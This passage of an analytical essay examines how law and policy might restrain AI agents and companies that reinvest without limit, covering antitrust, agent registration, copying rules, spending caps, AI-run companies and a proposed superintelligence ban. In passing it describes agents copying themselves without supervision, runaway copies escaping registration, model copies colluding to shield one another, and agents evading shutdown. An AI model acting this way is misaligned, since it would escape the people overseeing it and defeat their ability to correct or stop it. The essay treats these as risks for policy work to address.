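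A bounded agent would seldom volunteer to join a coalition against an expansionist. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million of hardware to an expansionist, an expected loss of $100,000. If joining costs the agent $50,000 a year and lowers the chance only to 0.99%, it reduces the expected loss by just $1,000 a year. Unless its own contribution is decisive, the agent serves its goal better by staying out.

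A principal could instead make policing its agent's task. An agent told to inspect 500 companies a month has a bounded goal and doesn't need to care whether expansionists win. This gives the agent a reason to police, but each principal would still prefer that someone else pay for the inspections.

Copying could help prevent free riding. If a developer instructs ten thousand copies of a model to refuse business from any agent whose owner won't open its accounts to inspection, all of them will refuse, and none can leave the job to the others. Refusing a deal also takes fairly little effort or sacrifice, like ridicule in a foraging band. However, the copies would share blind spots, and a developer able to shut others out of so much trade might become the next agent that needs restraining.

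The wording of the goal also matters. "Make a takeover as unlikely as possible" is an open-ended goal, like playing chess as well as possible. A fixed enforcement budget avoids this but may be too small. To hold expansionists at 40% of resources against an 8-point growth gap, enforcement has to cost them the equivalent of 3.2% of the world's resources every year. If each dollar of enforcement costs expansionists $5, everyone else has to spend about 1% of their resources each year. If it costs expansionists only $1, everyone else has to spend more than 5%. Enforcement spending, like spending on firewalls, also widens the growth gap.

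### The backlash against AI companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They are suing under a California law against unfair competition, and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They also claim that developing superintelligence or AI that improves itself is unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

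The suit is an attempt to overcome free riding. Four small organizations are paying for a suit that would benefit everyone if they are right. They also complain that dealing with the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work.

Public opinion may be on their side, although the evidence is rough. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), which announces the suit, also promotes an article headlined "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately". As a plaintiff, Public Citizen is hardly neutral, and people who tell a pollster that AI should stop may still pay for it. Elections can have more effect. According to Swenson, the Democrats who won back control of Congress in November stress the need to regulate AI, while President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves. But people vote on many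 issues, so the result is weak evidence of their views on AI.

None of this has clearly slowed any company's growth yet. The suit is three weeks old. When Bot Mutiny reported on it the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Some chief executives have said they would support slower development, but Anthropic was still heading for its stock market listing. Stronger evidence of a slowdown would be customers leaving, lenders charging the companies more, or towns refusing their data centers, on a scale large enough to affect spending on computing power.

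The plaintiffs are suing five companies at once, which avoids weakening one leading developer only to help another defendant. An order against all five would still leave other companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and developers abroad free to expand.

The complaint could also discourage companies from talking about the risks of AI. It cites their own warnings that AI might destroy humanity, and Swenson mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. If such statements make a company easier to sue, its lawyers will probably advise it to say less about the risks while it continues to grow.

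## Could antitrust, licensing and capital limits stop unchecked growth?

No general law in the United States forbids a company to grow, so the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November couldn't sue them just for being too big. Existing laws restrict only some ways of growing. Governments could add limits on how agents copy themselves, what they own and how much they spend, but most would fail if an owner could get around them by running more agents.

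### What antitrust law reaches

American antitrust law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It also forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means, such as contracts that shut rivals out, but monopoly itself is legal. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court made an exception for growth that comes from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". European Union law likewise lets companies hold a dominant position but forbids them from abusing it.

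American law similarly bars a bank, in general, from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but lets a bank pass 10% by attracting more customers.

In 1945 a federal appeals court came close to treating relentless expansion as an offense when it ruled against Alcoa, which made over 90% of the new aluminum ingot sold in the United States. Alcoa had kept doubling its capacity before anyone else could enter the market, and Judge Learned Hand considered this an effective way to exclude competitors. Under that reasoning, an AI company that built data centers far ahead of demand might be breaking the law. Later courts and regulators, however, have mostly treated building for expected demand as ordinary competition.

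Antitrust law is also meant to preserve competition, the process described in the argument from selection. Suppose a court splits an expansionist company that holds 40% of all resources into four equal companies, and each continues to reinvest everything. Each now holds only 10%, which makes it harder for any of them to dominate the others or buy political influence. But together they still hold 40%, and bounded agents lose share as fast as before. Antitrust law can even obstruct efforts to limit growth, because an agreement between AI companies to build fewer data centers might count as an illegal restriction of output.

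### Cases that involve AI companies

In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants access to WhatsApp during an antitrust investigation. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators feared Meta's terms would leave only its own assistant on the platform. Meta then offered access for a fee, which the Commission considered too high for competitors to sustain. The order lasts until June 2029 unless the investigation ends sooner, and Meta risks fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission's full decision rejects Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the exclusion.

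The order stops Meta from using one product to protect another, but it doesn't make Meta smaller. It also makes it easier for some very large rivals to expand. Meta has complained that the order benefits OpenAI.

American antitrust cases have had mixed results. A judge found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. In September 2025 the judge barred it from making exclusive deals for its search engine or its Gemini assistant, but let it keep its Chrome browser. Two months later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost a case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The judge in that case found that the FTC hadn't shown that Meta still had a monopoly.

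The FTC had filed that case almost five years earlier. If expansionists held 10% of resources when such a case began and grew 30 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, they would hold a third by the end. The Commission's order against Meta is partly a response to this problem. Chan notes that the Commission has occasionally used temporary orders since critics complained that its investigations were too slow to restrain large technology companies.

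An FTC staff report (2025) also examined partnerships between AI developers and the largest cloud companies, including Alphabet and Amazon. Such a deal might give a cloud company influence over a developer without a full merger. In September 2026 the FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The investigation concerns possible harm to consumers, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026), and it began a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves. A company that treated its customers well could satisfy the FTC and keep growing.

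### Registering and licensing agents

Registration lets a government know which agents exist and who is responsible for them. Licensing goes further by requiring permission before anyone deploys an agent or a model, so a government could refuse permission to an owner that grew too large, or withdraw it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a two-level registration system for AI agents proposed by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give each agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, the party responsible for deploying it, the data it may use and how independently it acts. Deployers would receive legal protections as an incentive to choose standard registration. None of these entries would show what an agent controls or what happens to its profits, so a regulator would need further information to recognize an expansionist.

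Governments are moving toward registration at different speeds. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and safety certification, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The EU has a registry for AI systems whose uses the law lists as high-risk, but *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that most agents probably fall outside that list. The registry also doesn't restrict what a system does once it is running. *AI Identity* (2026) compared five jurisdictions and found that the United States has no federal law on AI identity.

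### Rules about copying

Müller and colleagues want to regulate how AI systems reproduce and what their successors inherit. Their main proposals, which The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarizes, are:

- **Replication:** a person must approve any action by which an AI system deploys itself or starts running on computers of its own.
- **Heredity:** reviewers check the origin of adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behavior) and of models that developers make by merging others.
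- **Selection:** developers routinely test for deception, so that deceptive variants lose out.

They also call for licenses, audits and staged releases. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think above all that human control of AI reproduction must be centralized and "absolute and complete", because partial control favors any AI that escapes it.

These rules would do more against agents that copy themselves than against companies that grow. Suppose a person had to approve every job at the report-selling company described earlier, which starts 30,400 jobs a month after five years. At five minutes each, the approvals would require about 16 full-time employees. At $50 an hour, each approval would cost about $4 out of a $100 profit, so the company's growth would slow only from 10% to 9.6% a month. The reviewers would have no reason to reject any one job, since each is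 harmless and ends on time.

Rana and Singh think that regulators first need a way to tell when a group of agents can evolve. They propose checking for five properties:

1. Agents can start new instances without a person.
2. Prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later agents.
3. Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
4. Some variants do better than others, for example because they earn more or avoid detection.
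5. Agents can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

In Continual Harness, for example, an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. These changes provide inheritance and variation even if nobody retrains the model.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each lineage. They would allow a release only if agents can't rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers can revoke every variant. Before release, developers would also have to pass shutdown tests set in advance, including tests in unfamiliar conditions.

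Most of these thresholds are prohibitions rather than quantities. A regulator could add a numerical threshold by measuring how many successors the average agent starts without a person's approval. If the average is 0.9, 1,000 agents produce about 9,000 descendants before the lineage dies out. If it is 1.1, there are about 117,000 agents after 50 generations, and the number keeps rising. But the average would have to stay below one in every environment the agents could reach, because a single lineage above one could grow without limit.

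### Capital and spending limits

Bank regulation already makes growth more expensive for the largest banks. Under international rules, the biggest and most interconnected banks have to finance more of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses if loans fail. This extra requirement starts at 1% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and rises in steps to 3.5%. Regulators left the top step empty at first to discourage banks from growing into it.

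Suppose a bank earns $1.20 a year on every $100 of assets and must fund $10 of that $100 with its own money. If it reinvests all its profit, it can grow by 12% a year. A surcharge that raises the requirement to $13.50 would cut that maximum growth rate to 8.9%.

A similar surcharge would barely affect an AI company that doesn't borrow. If the company earns 20% a year on its data centers and has to keep 3.5% of its wealth in safe assets that earn 2%, its growth slows by 0.6 percentage points. To close an 8-point growth gap, it would have to keep 44% of its wealth in safe assets. A government could still apply such a requirement only to the very largest owners, leaving small companies free to grow.

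Stock trading offers a model for controlling software that acts too fast for people to supervise. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had a market access rule, which requires brokers that connect traders to stock exchanges to block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must control the block, so a trader's software can't switch it off. The rule works only if brokers follow it. In August 2012 faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes when it had only 212 orders to fill, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC found that the account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any automatic control.

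AI agents that can pay for things could have the same kind of limits. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests digital permissions that would, for example, let one agent spend up to $100 and another make commitments of up to $10,000. A public registry would list each permission. A seller's software would check the registry before every transaction, and any purchase above the agent's limit would fail, much as a card payment over the card's limit does.

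A fixed limit on an agent's total monthly spending turns exponential growth into linear growth. An agent that starts with $10,000 and earns 10% a month has about $3 million after five years if it can reinvest everything. If it can spend no more than $10,000 a month, it earns $1,000 a month and has only $70,000. However, its owner could restore exponential growth by starting another agent, with its own limit, each time the idle profits reached $10,000. A limit on each purchase is weaker, because the agent can make more purchases. So is a limit that rises with the agent's wealth, as a trader's credit limit often does, because the agent can keep compounding.

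### Whether an AI can own property

Under American and European law, an AI system can't own property in its own name. Delaware, where many American companies register, also requires a corporation's directors to be human. Limited liability companies have more flexible rules, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognize some organizations governed by software. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that people can already put software in control of a company by writing an agreement that binds the company to follow the software's decisions.

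Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for this purpose, the A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. Any action that carried the company's digital signature would legally count as the company's own, even if a low-level agent had exceeded its instructions. Victims could sue the company for whatever it owned, and could reach the owners' personal wealth in some cases, such as when there was fraud or the company had too little money to cover its risks. The proposal would eventually require any AI agent that takes significant actions in public to work through an A-corp.

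They offer two main arguments for letting AI-run companies hold property:

- **Deterrence.** An owner often can't foresee what an agent will do, so punishing the owner prevents little. An agent that needs the company's money for its goal has a reason to avoid fines, whether or not it cares about the law.
- **Control of runaway copies.** A model that copied itself to another computer would have no company and no bank account. Sellers of computing power would prefer registered customers, because only those contracts would have legal protection.

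Both arguments rely on instrumental pressure, which works better here as a deterrent than as a limit on growth. Arbel and colleagues also expect selection to improve these companies, because badly managed ones will run out of money and disappear. But that process doesn't favor companies that stop growing when they have enough. If a permanent company kept its agents' goals stable and reinvested its profits, premise 3 would be more plausible, because the goals could outlast any particular model.

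In 2018, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned that companies with no human in control would let software accumulate wealth while hiding that it is software, and that governments often can't tell who controls the companies they register. A-corps would partly address this by requiring identifiable human owners. But an owner who never reads the accounts does little to restrain the company. Banning AI systems from owning property wouldn't change that, since the same person could hold the money and approve every request. For limiting growth, human ownership matters less than whether someone outside the company can see its accounts and take money out.

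### Adding up one owner's holdings

A cap of $1 million per agent doesn't limit the total capital of an owner who runs a thousand agents with $1 million each. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each company to discourage people from creating huge numbers of them. Those costs might stop someone from setting up a company for every small task, but they wouldn't stop an owner from getting around a cap. If registration cost $500, an owner who wanted to control $1 billion through a thousand companies would pay $500,000, or 0.05% of the total.

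The cap therefore has to apply to everything one owner controls. American commodity regulators already do this when they limit the size of a trader's bet on the price of wheat or oil. With some exceptions, they add together all accounts that the trader controls or in which the trader owns at least 10%.

An ownership threshold can also miss large holdings. An investor who owned 9.9% of each of a thousand companies that had $1 million apiece would have a $99 million stake that counted as zero. Regulators would need to look for actual control, such as a contract that lets the investor choose every company's agents. They would also need to know who the owners are, which is harder since the US Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 from having to report their owners to the federal government.

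Agents could also act together without a common owner. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins who are equally happy if either one succeeds. If a court fines one twin, the other still has her own money, and one may even confess to the other's offenses to protect her. Copies of a model that share a goal could behave the same way even if a thousand different people owned them. Regulators who added up holdings by owner would miss such a group, and if they added them up by model, they would wrongly combine agents that merely use the same software. They could better identify these groups by looking for evidence that agents give each other money and get nothing in return.

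Even a perfectly enforced cap on ownership limits only how much each owner holds. If each owner could hold at most 5% of the world's computing power, twenty expansionists could still control all of it. Bounded agents would keep a share only if something else protected it, such as a tax that returned part of the expansionists' gains to everyone else.

### Borders and lobbying

An owner can move agents to another country in seconds, though moving a data center takes much longer. Suppose countries with 90% of the world's resources prevent expansionists from outgrowing anyone within their borders, while expansionists hold everything in the remaining countries and grow 8 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world. The expansionists would hold half of all resources in about 27 years, or in about seven if they grew 30 points faster.

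Countries with strict rules would have some power over the others. Meta is American, but it has a strong reason to obey the European Commission because it wants European customers. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognize one another's AI-run companies only if those companies meet minimum standards. They cite the Basel Accords, the agreements behind international bank capital rules, as a precedent. A country could also refuse to deal with agents from countries that don't add up an owner's holdings. That would work much better if the largest markets and the main makers of AI chips all took part.

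Rules also have to survive lobbying by the companies they restrict. In August 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started a political fund with over $100 million to oppose strict state rules on AI. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight, while President Trump has resisted it.

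Large companies may have selfish reasons to support some rules. A flat license fee of $10 million a year takes 0.01% of the wealth of a company with $100 billion, but 10% of the wealth of one with $100 million. It would slow small bounded developers far more than the largest expansionists, so a license meant to restrain growth should cost more as the holder gets bigger.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

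Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more sweeping bill in September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, propose to:

- ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules for reviewing models;
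- have the agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands;
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty";
- seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The bill targets what AI systems can do, not how much anyone owns. The company that sells reports could keep reinvesting as long as its agents stayed below the forbidden level of ability. But the pause could narrow the growth gap if expansionists depend on better models to stay ahead. Preventing agents from evading shutdown would also help maintain the removal rate, since people can't remove agents they can't switch off. Dissolving a company would reduce expansionists' share only if no other expansionist bought its data centers.

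The definition could cause trouble because the strongest current models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, and the ban also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so. A court might therefore have to decide whether companies must withdraw products that many people use every day. Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances somewhat, but Trump could still veto it.

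### What restricting competition might cost

Carlsmith favors restricting competition that rewards a desire for power, but the idea also frightens him. Whoever imposed the restrictions would have to predict which values were going to win and stop them early. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He also warns that people who want more central control tend to picture their favorite version of it, and might instead get totalitarian rule, or stagnation in which protected incumbents keep out newcomers.

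One reply is that limits can be much narrower than this. Bank surcharges and limits on commodity trading have operated in democracies for years without anyone deciding which goals or inventions to allow. A rule that applied only to owners with at least 5% of the world's computing power could apply to at most twenty owners. Legislators could also give such a rule an expiry date, so a mistake wouldn't last.

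This reply is convincing for companies with visible owners and accounts, because a government only has to slow the largest owners enough to close the growth gap. It is less convincing for agents that copy themselves without an owner, since a few survivors could start the process again. The complete central control that Müller and colleagues recommend is close to what Carlsmith fears, at least if it extends to every model people run on their own computers. A ban on unsupervised self-copying would be narrower, and even Boudry, who doubts that the danger is near, supports one.

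Adding up holdings would also give governments a list of who runs which agents that they could use against their critics. Arbel and colleagues propose a partial safeguard modeled on credit cards. A seller would see only that an agent had a valid registration, and the owner's name would stay hidden unless investigators obtained it through a legal process. This protects people only as long as courts are willing to refuse the government's requests.
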